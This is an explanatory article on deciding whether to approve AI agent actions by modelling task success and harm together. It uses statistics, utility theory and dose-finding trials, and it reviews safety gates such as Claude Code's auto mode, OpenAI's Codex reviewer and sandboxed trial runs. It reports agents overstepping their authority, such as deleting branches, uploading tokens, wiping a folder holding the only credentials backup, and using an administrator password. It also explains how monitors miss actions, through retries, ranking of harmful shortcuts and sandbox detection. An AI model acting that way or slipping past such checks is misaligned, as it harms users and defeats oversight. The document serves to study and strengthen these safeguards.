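# Joint Modeling of Task Success and Harm for AI Agent Actions

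## What task success and harm mean for an agent's action

Joint modeling of task success and harm is a method for deciding whether to let an AI agent carry out a proposed action. It estimates how likely the action is to complete its task, how likely it is to cause harm, and how likely it is to do both. Separate estimates of success and harm do not determine how often the two occur together, so two actions can have the same chance of success and the same chance of harm but very different chances of both. Designers of approval systems disagree about whether this difference should change the decision.

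### Agents, actions, runs and gates

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding" software, which gives the model tools so that it can take a range of actions at its own discretion. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company behind the Claude models, points out that testing "an agent" means testing the model and the scaffolding together. A probability of success therefore applies to the model and scaffolding in combination, and it can change when either one changes.

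An action is one step that the agent takes, such as a shell command, an edit to a file, an email or a movement of a robot arm. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) formally describe how an agent acts in *BeSafe-Bench*, a set of 1,312 test tasks for web, phone and robot agents. At each step, the agent selects an action based on the instruction, its observations so far and its previous actions. The action changes the state of the environment and returns a new observation. The observation shows only part of the state, which is one reason nobody can be sure beforehand what an action will do.

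A run, also called a trial, an episode or a trajectory, is one complete attempt at a task and usually contains many actions. Anthropic's engineers advise running each task several times, because the same agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next.

A gate is a rule that approves, blocks or escalates a proposed action before the agent executes it. To escalate is to pass the decision to someone else, usually a person. A person or software can apply this rule. In the manual mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user is asked before the agent edits a file or runs a command that could modify the system. In auto mode, a separate classifier model reviews the actions instead. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), auto mode is becoming the standard setting on several of the company's plans, so software now applies the gate for many users.

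*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a software gate for robots. The gate sends the instruction, the current camera images, a short history and the proposed action to a decision model, which returns a safety score between 0 and 1. If the score is above a fixed threshold, the robot takes the action. Otherwise the gate blocks it and the planning model has to propose another. The score measures only safety, not how likely the action is to finish the task.

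### Why success and harm need separate labels

Success (S) is the event that the agent meets the task's stated goal, whatever else happens. Whether it occurred depends on the state of the world afterwards. In an example from Anthropic's engineers, a flight-booking agent ends by announcing that it has booked a flight, but it has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database. Success also depends heavily on how the test's designers wrote the goal. Claude Opus 4.5 once found a loophole in an airline policy and got the simulated customer a better result than the designers had foreseen, but the test recorded a failure.

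Harm, or H, is the event that the agent exceeds its authorization or causes damage, whether or not it completes the task. Harm can occur without an attacker. The entries Anthropic has published from its internal log of agent misbehavior include an agent that deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction, one that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and one that attempted to migrate a production database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness.

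Researchers define harm differently. Zhu and colleagues include potential harm, such as carrying a knife over a person's hand. Li and colleagues count only actions that visibly changed the environment, and exclude risky intentions that had no visible effect. Harm rates from the two benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable.

A single label is not enough to evaluate an agent's action, because an action can complete the task and still cause harm. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, includes an instruction to clear the user's YouTube history on a machine whose browser also holds other history. An agent can meet this goal by deleting only the YouTube entries or by wiping the entire browser history, but the second approach also destroys history the user wanted to keep.

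Failure, by contrast, can make an agent look safer than it is. Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI, 2026), which worked with its Korean counterpart to examine data leakage by agents, warns that an agent that fails to execute a task may look safe simply because it never got far enough to leak anything. Li and colleagues had this problem with their phone tasks, where agents completed at most about a quarter of the tasks and seldom reached the risky step. They call the resulting safety figures artificially inflated.

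Combining the success and harm labels gives four outcomes: harmless success, harmful success, harmless failure and harmful failure. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the same four categories for robots. They separate a robot that completed its task safely from one that struck someone on the way, which a success label alone would not show. They also separate a robot that gave up cautiously from one that failed and created a danger.

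### Two repairs with the same odds

Suppose that a company's nightly billing job has stopped working and the staff ask an agent to get it running again.

Action A is a clumsy repair in which the agent proposes to rewrite the job's settings and restart the job, using only the permissions the staff gave it. Out of a hundred such repairs, eighty work and damage nothing. Ten fail and change nothing. In the remaining ten, the job crashes halfway and corrupts invoices in the database, so the company still has a broken job and must also fix the invoices.

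Action B is a repair script that may use a credential the agent was not given. The script first tries the agent's own permissions, which are enough in 70 of 100 cases. In the other 30, it looks for an administrator's password in a settings file that the agent is allowed to read. In 10 of those cases, it finds one and logs in with it, and the job runs. In the remaining 20, it finds no password and stops, leaving the job broken.

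| | Action A | Action B | S and H independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless success | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Harmful success | 0 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Harmful failure | 0.10 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Harmless failure | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| P(S) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| P(H) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A marginal probability is the probability of one event alone. P(S) is the sum of the two success cells, and P(H) is the sum of the two harmful ones. The joint probability, P(S and H), is the harmful-success cell, which is 0 for A and 0.1 for B. A gate that receives only the marginals gets 0.8 and 0.1 for both actions, so it must return the same verdict on them whatever its limits are. The staff might want different verdicts, because a harmful run of A leaves the job down and someone will investigate, whereas a harmful run of B leaves everything working. How much that difference should count depends on the value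 one assigns to each cell.

Two events are independent when their joint probability equals the product of their marginals, here 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The last column of the table shows an action for which success and harm are independent. The product is too high for repair A, where harm never accompanies success, and too low for repair B, so a designer who has only the marginals would get the wrong joint probability for both repairs by multiplying them.

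The gate lacks only one number. As Olivier and Bell (2013) explain in *Effect Sizes for 2×2 Contingency Tables*, once the marginals are fixed, any one cell determines the other three. Here the marginals are P(S) and P(H). If j is the probability of harmful success, then harmless success is P(S) − j, harmful failure is P(H) − j, and harmless failure is 1 − P(S) − P(H) + j. The same arithmetic is useful for checking published results. For a robot model called OpenVLA, Li and colleagues report a success rate of 49.81%, a safety rate of 58.52% and a harmless-success rate of 30%. These rates imply a harmful-failure rate of 21.67%, but the table lists 51.67%, and the row adds up to 130%.

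Many benchmarks merge some of the cells, and the information lost depends on which cells they merge. *BARC-Bench* (2026), which gives agents ordinary requests with risky consequences, sorts runs into safe completions, deferrals (the agent stops and asks) and unsafe runs. Zhu and colleagues also let harm take precedence over completion. Labels like these distinguish A, with 80% safe completions, from B, with 70%. But they put harmful successes and harmful failures in the same category, so readers can't calculate P(S) from the totals. If all ten of A's harmful runs had fixed the job, its scores would be the same, but its true success rate would be 90%. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, merges harmless outcomes in some of its records, which carry only the label "safe" whether the agent finished the work or made a permitted stop.

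### Measuring how far harm goes with success

A conditional probability is the probability of one event among the cases where another has occurred. P(H given S) is the joint probability of H and S divided by P(S). For B it is 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125, so one successful repair in eight used the stolen password. P(H given failure) is the probability of a harmful failure divided by the probability of any failure, which for A is 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5.

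The probability that a harmful run succeeds, P(S given H), can differ from the probability that a successful run is harmful, P(H given S). In B, every harmful run succeeds, so P(S given H) is 1, but only one success in eight is harmful, so P(H given S) is 1/8. The two are also easy to confuse in published figures. In *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of workspace agents, 97% of the unsafe runs completed their task, while 71% of the completed runs were unsafe.

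Several statistics summarize the relation between two yes-or-no events in one number. The simplest is the covariance, P(S and H) − P(S) × P(H), which is the difference between the actual joint probability and the joint probability if the events were independent. It is −0.08 for A and +0.02 for B. The sign shows whether the events occur together more or less often than they would if independent, but the size is hard to interpret because it depends on how common the two events are.

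The phi coefficient is meant to cure that. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to events coded as 0 and 1:

φ = [P(S and H) − P(S) × P(H)] / √[P(S) × (1 − P(S)) × P(H) × (1 − P(H))]

The denominator is √(0.8 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.12 for both repairs, so phi is −0.67 for A and 0.17 for B. By the usual convention for correlations, where 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium, B's phi is fairly small. But it is the highest phi possible with these marginals, because harm in B happens only when the repair succeeds.

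The cap comes from the mismatch between the marginals. As Olivier and Bell show, phi can cover its full range from −1 to +1 only when both events have a probability of one half, and it can reach +1 only when the two marginals are equal. In a medical study with two equal groups and death as the outcome, half of the patients would have to die before a perfect correlation was even possible. An agent that mostly succeeds and seldom does harm is a long way from that. When harm is the rarer event, the highest possible phi is

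√[P(H) × (1 − P(S)) / (P(S) × (1 − P(H)))]

which gives 0.17 for B. If harm fell to one run in a hundred and still happened only in successful runs, phi could be no higher than 0.05. A safety team that watched phi alone would see the association fade as its agent improved, although the pattern had not changed at all. Some statisticians divide phi by its maximum, which would bring B up to 1, but Olivier and Bell pass on a warning against doing this when the marginals lie far apart, as they do here.

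The odds ratio has no such cap. It is the odds of harm among successes divided by the odds of harm among failures:

odds ratio = (harmful success × harmless failure) / (harmless success × harmful failure)

The odds ratio equals 1 under independence and rises above 1 when harm is more common in successful runs than in failed ones. An empty cell can push it to 0 or infinity. B has no harmful failures, so its odds ratio is infinite, while A's is 0. If one run in a thousand moved from harmful success to harmful failure, with the harmless cells adjusted to keep the marginals, B's odds ratio would drop to about 28, even though that shift in outcomes would hardly matter to anyone running the billing job.

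People also misread the odds ratio, usually as the relative risk, which is P(H given S) divided by P(H given failure). *Overestimation of Relative Risk and Prevalence Ratio* treats the odds ratio as an approximation of the relative risk only when the outcome is rare. With risks of 0.6 and 0.3, the relative risk is 2 and the odds ratio is 3.5. The relative risk is easier to explain, but *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* notes that it too becomes zero or infinite when one group has no events.

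| | Action A | Action B | S and H independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance | −0.08 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Phi | −0.67 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Odds ratio | 0 | infinite | 1 |
| P(H given S) | 0 | 0.125 | 0.10 |
| P(H given failure) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.10 |

The two conditional risks are safer to report. They stay finite when a cell is empty, and they are easy to interpret. Half of A's failures do damage, and an eighth of B's successes involve a break-in. Each risk should be reported with the number of runs it is based on, because an agent that usually succeeds produces few failures to learn from. A hundred runs of B would contain about twenty failures, none of them harmful. But even if the true risk of harm in a failed run were 14%, slightly higher than the one-eighth risk in a successful run, twenty failures would all be harmless about one time in twenty. A hundred runs are therefore too few to establish that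 harm is more common in B's successes than in its failures.

People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about what a gate should do with A and B. The simplest rule sets a minimum for P(S) and a separate maximum for P(H), so both repairs pass or both fail. Another option is to assign a value to each of the four cells and approve an action when its expected value is high enough. A stricter rule counts only harmless success, so A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.7. A statistical approach tunes the gate on past runs so that several risks stay below their limits with a stated level of confidence. If the joint probability is unknown, a cautious designer can assume the least favorable value that the marginals allow.

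## The case for two separate approval limits

The dual-threshold rule approves an action if the estimated P(S) is at least a limit s and the estimated P(H) is at most a limit h. The people responsible for the agent choose both limits beforehand. With s = 0.75 and h = 0.15, both repairs of the billing job pass. If they lower h to 0.05, both repairs fail, and so does any repair with a 6% chance of harm, even one with a 99% chance of success.

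### Why the limits should stay apart

Defenders of the rule like this rigidity. If a gate adds up gains and losses, a valuable enough task can justify almost any risk. The person who gains is also often not the person who gets hurt. In repair B, the company gets its billing job back, but the administrator whose password the script used never agreed to that exchange.

Regulators in other industries set limits of this kind, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, regardless of how many passengers are on the plane. The UK nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

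Koessler and colleagues write about decisions to train or release a model, but several of their arguments also apply to single actions. A limit links an estimate to a decision, so nobody can ignore a worrying estimate. Fixing the limit in advance also protects a company from its own incentive to decide afterwards that the risk was acceptable. But a company that can't change the limit may still be tempted to produce a low estimate. For this reason, and because estimates of large-scale AI risks are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. A dual-threshold gate goes further, because its two estimates determine every approval.

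The staff still have to trade success against harm once, when they pick h, although defenders also claim that the rule needs no exchange rate between the two. In the industries that Koessler and colleagues describe, a risk threshold measures only harm, but the people who choose its level also consider benefits, and a more beneficial activity can get a looser limit. The rule does spare the staff from weighing success against harm for every action, which can be very hard. Maritime regulators, for example, tried to work out how much benefit to society outweighs one death. They borrowed the ratio from aviation and measured the benefit by company revenue, a measure that would miss much of what AI might contribute to basic science.

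The remaining arguments are about organization. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a second agent reviews requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to act outside its sandbox. The sandbox limits access to files and the network. OpenAI optimizes the main agent to complete tasks, which creates pressure to treat an approval step as another obstacle. The reviewer has a narrower job, and its developers can evaluate and improve it separately. A security team could likewise be responsible for h and tighten it without changing the success estimate.

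The two estimates can also use different data. OpenAI measured usability on real internal traffic, where the reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that reached it. That traffic contained too few dangerous requests to measure safety, so the team used synthetic cases. The reviewer denied 90.3% of the overeager actions and 99.3% of the prompt injections, in which text planted in a file or web page redirects the agent. Estimating P(S and H) directly would require runs labeled for both success and harm, and real harmful runs are scarce.

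### Gates that judge harm alone

OpenAI's reviewer and Claude Code's auto mode apply only half of the rule. They judge whether an action is dangerous or unauthorized but set no minimum for P(S), so in effect s = 0. The robot gate in *LEASH* does the same. The two coding gates also don't compare a stated probability with a numerical limit h. Their strictness depends on the model and on how strongly its instructions favor blocking.

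Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design. File reads, searches and edits inside the project folder skip the classifier, partly because version control lets the user review the edits later. Other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go through a fast yes-or-no filter instructed to err toward blocking. If the filter flags an action, the same model reviews it again, this time reasoning before it decides. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier to approve an action. When the classifier denies an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach.

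| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% figure is the most relevant because it comes from real attempts by an agent to do more than the user had authorized. It is also the least certain, because 17% of 52 is about nine actions, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 cases come from sessions in which an employee denied the action or someone flagged it later, so the set excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed.

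Whether a 17% miss rate is good depends on the alternative. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all checks, and arguably a step back for people who review every action carefully. Few people may review that carefully. In a later experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode stopped 89% of them. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer would. But their attention also faded, and their block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

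Data exfiltration, which means sending code or secrets somewhere external, is now also a category in auto mode, and it fits the first argument for the rule exactly. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve it, so a user who wants to do it anyway has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

### Bounding the probability of harm

A gate's miss rate describes its record over many actions and does not guarantee anything about the next one. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) keeps the harm limit but replaces the estimate with an upper bound on the probability that an action violates a safety specification under the true theory of how the world works. The system computes this bound for each action before the agent takes it. Nobody knows the true theory, so the system keeps a set of candidate theories and updates their posteriors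 after each observation. A theory's posterior is how plausible it is given the data so far.

Suppose there are three theories about repair B, with posteriors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Under these theories, the chance that the script finds and uses the administrator's password is 1%, 5% and 40% respectively. The average, weighted by the posteriors, is 6.1%, so the repair passes a limit of 10%. If the third theory is true, the gate has approved a repair with a 40% chance of a break-in.

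Bengio and colleagues would multiply each theory's posterior by its harm probability, which gives 0.006, 0.015 and 0.04, and use the theory with the largest product. Here that is the third theory, so the gate uses its harm probability of 40% and blocks the repair. They prove that, with enough data, the true probability of harm is no higher than the harm probability selected this way. The proof assumes that the true theory is in the set and has a prior probability above zero, that all the theories make different predictions, and that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. It doesn't specify how much data is enough.

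An agent's own actions change what it observes, so the draws are not independent in practice. A second result does without that assumption. The system ranks the theories by plausibility and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

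P(H given the action, under the true theory) ≤ the highest P(H given the action) among the kept theories

and this holds at every step and for every action at once. In the example, α = 0.2 keeps the first two theories and gives a bound of 5%, while α = 0.05 keeps all three and gives 40%.

The guarantee can require a very cautious gate. If 1,024 theories start out equally plausible and the designer accepts a 5% chance that the bound fails, α has to be below 0.00005. The gate then keeps theories with very little support and blocks any action that looks dangerous under even one of them.

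Bengio and colleagues tested this in a small simulation where an agent chooses among ten options with uncertain rewards. If a reward exceeds a threshold, a device explodes and the episode ends. With a very small α, the gate rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rejected little and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a gate that averaged over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

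The proposal also assumes that someone can supply data about harm. If the data record harm inaccurately, they will favor a theory that predicts what gets recorded as harm over one that predicts harm itself.

### When the estimate is an average

The rule requires P(H) for the specific action, but a gate often estimates harm for a whole group of actions that look alike. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks a coding agent to remove old build files and recompile. The agent proposes the command "make clean && make". This command deletes whatever the project's Makefile specifies, which is only the build folder in one project but the source code and the project's history in another.

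Suppose the destructive version exists in two of a hundred projects. A gate that reads only the command can do no better than estimate P(H) at 2% every time. That estimate is right on average, but the true value is 0 in 98 projects and 1 in the other two. No value of h can separate the two kinds of project, because they all get the same estimate. If h is 5%, the gate approves all hundred commands and two projects lose their code. If h is 1%, it blocks all hundred, including the 98 harmless ones.

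Wu and colleagues built a benchmark for this problem. It has 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool deletes or overwrites a file that it should leave alone. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Without a gate, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 62.7% with auto mode. The researchers ran auto mode with a classifier model from OpenAI, so the 62.7% figure does not measure the product as Anthropic ships it. A stricter approver, which had access to the full dialogue but not the command's effects, reduced harm to 17.6% but also blocked 61.8% of the safe twins.

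Averages also don't show which mistakes matter. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) examines classifiers that decide which permissions an agent gets for a task. For the fine-tuned classifier, permission to read databases made up 34% of excess permissions, weighted by severity.

A gate's miss rate therefore depends on the mix of actions it receives. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports on an outside stress test with deliberately ambiguous requests, in which authorized and unauthorized targets lay side by side. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 unauthorized actions, or 81%, compared with the 17% that Anthropic measured on real cases. The miss rate was 70.3% among actions that reached the classifier, so 51 of the 142 must have bypassed it because auto mode allows actions of their kind automatically.

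Defenders of the rule can reply that the estimate is at fault, not the limit, and the results of Wu and colleagues support them. Their gate, Caper, takes a snapshot of the agent's working environment, runs the command there with the network off, and records the effects. A separate model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise the system restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason. On the same benchmark, Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and blocked only 1% of the safe twins, and 7.8% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. The low rate of blocked safe twins depended on observing the effects. When the approver only predicted them from the command and the files it referred to, harm fell further, to 3.9%, but the gate still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins.

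A trial run doesn't remove all uncertainty. A program that depends on the time or on chance may behave differently the next time it runs, and malicious code may detect the sandbox and hold off its attack until it runs outside. The benchmarks Wu and colleagues used don't include attacks of this kind. The method also doesn't suit actions meant to have effects outside the sandbox, such as sending a payment, because restoring a snapshot can't bring the money back.

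### Choosing among the plans that pass

An agent can often do a task in more than one way. Suppose it drafts several plans, the gate removes those that break either limit, and the system runs the remaining plan with the highest estimated P(S). A harmful plan can still pass if the gate underestimates its harm, and if harmful shortcuts tend to succeed more often, such plans will tend to rank highest.

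*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) includes a task where this could happen. The user asks the agent to clean up a folder that holds junk, project files and an old backup with the only copy of the production credentials. A cautious agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest. Claude Code deleted every file, and the test recorded a success because the junk was gone. Deleting everything is a surer way to pass that test than stopping to ask.

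The effect can be large. Suppose five of the plans are harmful shortcuts, each more likely to succeed than any honest plan, and the gate misses each one with a probability of 17%, independently of the others. The gate stops all five with probability 0.83⁵, or about 39%. In the other 61% of cases, at least one shortcut passes and the system runs a harmful plan. The chance of a harmful action is therefore more than three times the gate's miss rate for a single plan.

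The ranking causes most of this. If there were also five honest plans and the system chose at random among the plans that passed, it would run a harmful one only about 13% of the time. If shortcuts succeeded less often than honest plans, ranking by P(S) would make the system safer, because it would always find an honest plan first. So the rule's safety depends on how success and harm are correlated across the plans, which the rule doesn't account for. Where shortcuts succeed more often, raising s makes the system less safe, because it eliminates the honest plans first.

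Independence is a strong assumption here. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. The gate would judge all five shortcuts in a session against the same ambiguous request, so it might well miss all of them or none. If the misses always came together, the chance that at least one shortcut passes would stay at 17%. The true chance is probably between 17% and 61%, and Anthropic's published figures aren't enough to narrow that range.

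An agent can also get several chances to pass the gate without drafting several plans, because it may try again after a denial. Auto mode returns control to the user after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. If misses are again assumed to be independent, an agent that proposed three harmful shortcuts in a row would get at least one past the gate 43% of the time. This is a pessimistic case because Anthropic instructs the agent to look for a safer path. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of its denials.

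A stricter limit reduces the chance of a harmful choice but blocks more harmless actions. Anthropic's fast filter on its own misses 6.6% of overeager actions, which would cut the chance of a harmful choice among five shortcuts from 61% to 29%, but it blocks about 21 times as many harmless actions as the full system. Bringing the chance below 5% would require a miss rate of about 1%. A designer could instead have the system run the plan with the lowest estimated harm among those that pass, though it would succeed less often.

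The bound from Bengio and colleagues deals with selection more directly. It holds for every action at once, so picking the most promising plan among those that pass can't break it. But the system must compute the posteriors exactly, and for any realistic agent a neural network would have to approximate them. The paper lists as an open problem how to make sure that the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. Errors in the estimates can also be hard to notice. In the paper's simulation, the gate looked cautious at high values of α because it overestimated harm for most actions, but it usually underestimated harm for actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

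Better estimates can reduce all of these errors, and statistical methods can tune the limits on past runs. But even with perfect estimates, the rule would treat repair A and repair B the same. Its defenders can accept this if harm is equally bad whether or not the task succeeds, because the marginals then determine an action's expected value.

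## The case for weighing the four outcomes together

Whether harm is equally bad when a task succeeds and when it fails is a value judgment. The people responsible for an agent can express theirs by assigning a number to each of the four outcomes. The gate multiplies each number by the estimated probability of that outcome and adds the results. It approves the action if the total, called the expected utility, is high enough.

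### How the joint probability enters the score

Harmless failure leaves everything as it was, so it makes a natural zero. Let a be the value of a harmless success, b the cost of a harmful failure and u the value of a harmful success. If j is P(S and H), the expected utility is

a × [P(S) − j] − b × [P(H) − j] + u × j

Collecting the terms that contain j gives

expected utility = a·P(S) − b·P(H) + k·P(S and H), where k = u − a + b

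The interaction term k measures how much the value of a success changes when harm occurs. A success adds a to the outcome's value if there is no harm, and u + b, the gap between a harmful success and a harmful failure, if there is. The difference between these two amounts is k. If k is zero, the joint probability drops out of the score and the gate needs only the two marginals. Otherwise, two actions with identical marginals can have different scores.

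Suppose the staff value a harmless repair of the billing job at 10 and harm at −50. Repair A never produces a harmful success, so it scores 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 3 whatever u is. Repair B's score depends on u.

| Value of harmful success (u) | What success adds when harm occurs | k | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 30 | 20 | 3 | 5 |
| −40 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| −50 | 0 | −10 | 3 | 2 |
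| −70 | −20 | −30 | 3 | 0 |

A value of −40 is appropriate if the harm doesn't affect the repair. The company loses 50 because it has to change the administrator's password and check what else the script touched, but it still has a working billing job worth 10. A value of −50 gives no credit for the repair. This is reasonable if company policy requires staff to undo whatever the agent did with the stolen password, because the company then loses the repair too.

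A value of −70 means success makes the harm worse. The restarted job might keep running with administrator rights and send wrong invoices to customers every night, whereas a failed attempt would have ended at the login. Success can also reduce the harm. If an agent corrupts some invoices but gets the job running, the job may be able to regenerate them, so a value of −20 would make sense.

Doing nothing also leaves the job broken and is worth 0, so the gate should block any action that scores below 0. At −70, B scores exactly 0.

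There is an interaction only if the same harm becomes better or worse because the task succeeded, so a low value for harmful success doesn't prove that there is one. The two repairs do different kinds of harm, and the staff may think a break-in is worse than corrupted invoices. If a break-in subtracts 80 whether or not the repair works, B's harmful success is worth 10 − 80 = −70 and B again scores 0, but k is zero. A gate with a separate estimate and penalty for each type of harm would then get the right score without any joint probability.

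### What an additive score assumes

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory is the usual justification for ranking actions by expected utility. If a person's preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms, such as transitivity, then that person's best choice is the one with the highest expected utility. Hall, Wilson and colleagues (2026) apply the theory to drug trials in *Defining Utility as a Measure of Preference Under Uncertainty in Phase I–II*. Because utilities are defined by choices between gambles, a person's choice between gambles can also show whether k is zero.

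The staff could be offered two coin flips. The first gives a harmless success on heads and a harmful failure on tails, while the second gives a harmful success on heads and a harmless failure on tails. In both flips, success and harm each have a probability of one half. The first is worth (10 − 50) / 2 = −20 and the second is worth u / 2, so they are equal only if u is −40. In general, the second is worth k / 2 more than the first.

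Decision theorists use the term "additive independence" for indifference between gambles with equal marginals. Peter Fishburn proved in 1965 that an additive utility function can represent a person's preferences if and only if the person has this indifference, and Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) covers the condition at length. For two yes-or-no events, the proof is short. If k is zero, the score depends only on the marginals, so gambles with equal marginals tie. If k is not zero, the two coin flips have different scores. Staff who prefer A to B therefore can't express that preference by adjusting a and b alone.

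Economists use the term "correlation aversion" for a preference that makes k positive. Scott Richard analyzed it in 1975, and Louis Eeckhoudt, Béatrice Rey and Harris Schlesinger described it using coin flips in 2007. A correlation-averse person would rather be sure of losing one of two good things than face an even chance of losing both or neither. For an agent's action, the two good things are a completed task and the absence of harm. Suppose one coin flip gives the staff both or neither, and a second always gives them exactly one. Correlation-averse staff prefer the second, so they also prefer B to A.

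These people dislike correlation between success and safety, though the name sounds like a dislike of success and harm occurring together. They think a loss hurts more when another loss has already happened. For example, a company with corrupted invoices may need a working billing job more than ever. Staff who choose −50 or −70 have the opposite preference, because they think a success is worth more when it is harmless. Both preferences are consistent with the axioms, so the theory doesn't determine the sign of k. The staff have to work out whether a success would help repair this particular harm or help spread it.

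### The precedent in dose-finding trials

Choosing a dose in early trials of cancer drugs is the most developed example of this kind of decision. Each patient may respond to the drug (efficacy), suffer a serious side effect (toxicity), both or neither.

Thall and Cook (2004), in *Dose-Finding Based on Efficacy–Toxicity Trade-Offs*, designed a method for a trial of pentostatin, a drug for patients whose transplanted cells were attacking their organs. The physician considered three combinations equally desirable: 15% efficacy with no toxicity, 25% efficacy with 30% toxicity, and 100% efficacy with 60% toxicity. A curve through these points, with a family of similar curves on either side, ranks all possible doses. The curves use only the marginal probabilities of efficacy and toxicity. The statistical model also includes a parameter for the association between the two, but the ranking doesn't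 use it directly, so two doses that differed only in the way A and B do would rank equally.

Other designs assign a score to each of the four outcomes. One of them, BOIN12, is used to find the dose with the highest utility, according to *Estimands for Early‐Phase Dose Optimization Trials in Oncology*. Efficacy without toxicity ideally gets the top score, and experts have to supply the scores for patients who have both outcomes or neither. *An overview of the BOIN design and its current extensions* (Ananthakrishnan, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes the family of Bayesian designs that includes BOIN12 as simple to operate. The trial team can work out the decisions in advance, so clinicians only have to look up the next dose in a table.

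*Phase I/II Design for Selecting Subgroup‐Specific Optimal Biological Doses for Prespecified Subgroups* scores patient outcomes from 0 for toxicity alone to 100 for efficacy alone. On this scale, k is the score for both outcomes plus the score for neither, minus 100. Hall and colleagues cite scores of 50 for both and 30 for neither as suitable for many settings, which makes k −20. In their main simulations they use 25 and 15, which makes k −60. Efficacy then adds 85 points for a patient without toxicity but only 25 for a patient with it.

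These values resemble the view that harm cancels a success, although a toxic response keeps part of its worth. Both sets rate efficacy with toxicity above having neither, because untreated cancer is a very bad outcome. They are a poor guide to the numbers for an agent, since leaving a billing job broken for another night is much less serious.

A simpler, additive rule subtracts a weighted probability of toxicity from the probability of efficacy. Tian, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Bayesian quasi-likelihood design for identifying the minimum effective dose* that this rule is a special case of scoring the four outcomes. They also estimate the joint probability without a correlation parameter, by estimating the probability of toxicity and then the probability of efficacy separately for patients with and without toxicity. A gate could do the same with P(H), P(S given H) and P(S given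 no harm), which together determine all four cells. For B, these are 0.1, 1 and 0.78.

### Does modeling the correlation lead to better choices?

*Dose-Finding Based on Bivariate Efficacy-Toxicity Outcome Using Archimedean Copula* argues that choosing a dose requires a joint model because efficacy and toxicity are probably correlated. Simulations support this view less than one might expect.

Cunanan and Koopmeiners (2014), in *Evaluating the performance of copula models in phase I-II clinical trials*, simulated trials with four doses and up to 45 patients. They generated the data with one of two copulas, which are formulas that combine two marginal distributions into a joint distribution. They then analyzed each dataset with the correct copula, the wrong copula and a model that assumed independence. Four of the five scenarios had a best dose. Under the strongest association simulated with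 one of the copulas, an odds ratio of 9, the independence model found that dose more often than the correct model in three of the four, including one where it succeeded in 77% of trials against 71%. In the fifth scenario, no dose worked well enough and the trial should have stopped. The correct model stopped 95% of these trials, compared with 91% for the independence model.

The likely reason is a lack of data. With 44 patients, the estimates for one of the copulas averaged about 0.2 when the true association was 0.8. A larger trial of 75 patients didn't change the overall result. Agent developers can run many more tests, but harm may be much rarer than toxicity is in these trials. If 27% of 45 patients suffer toxicity, the trial yields about twelve cases. If an agent does harm in 1% of its runs, its developers would need about 1,200 labeled runs to get as many.

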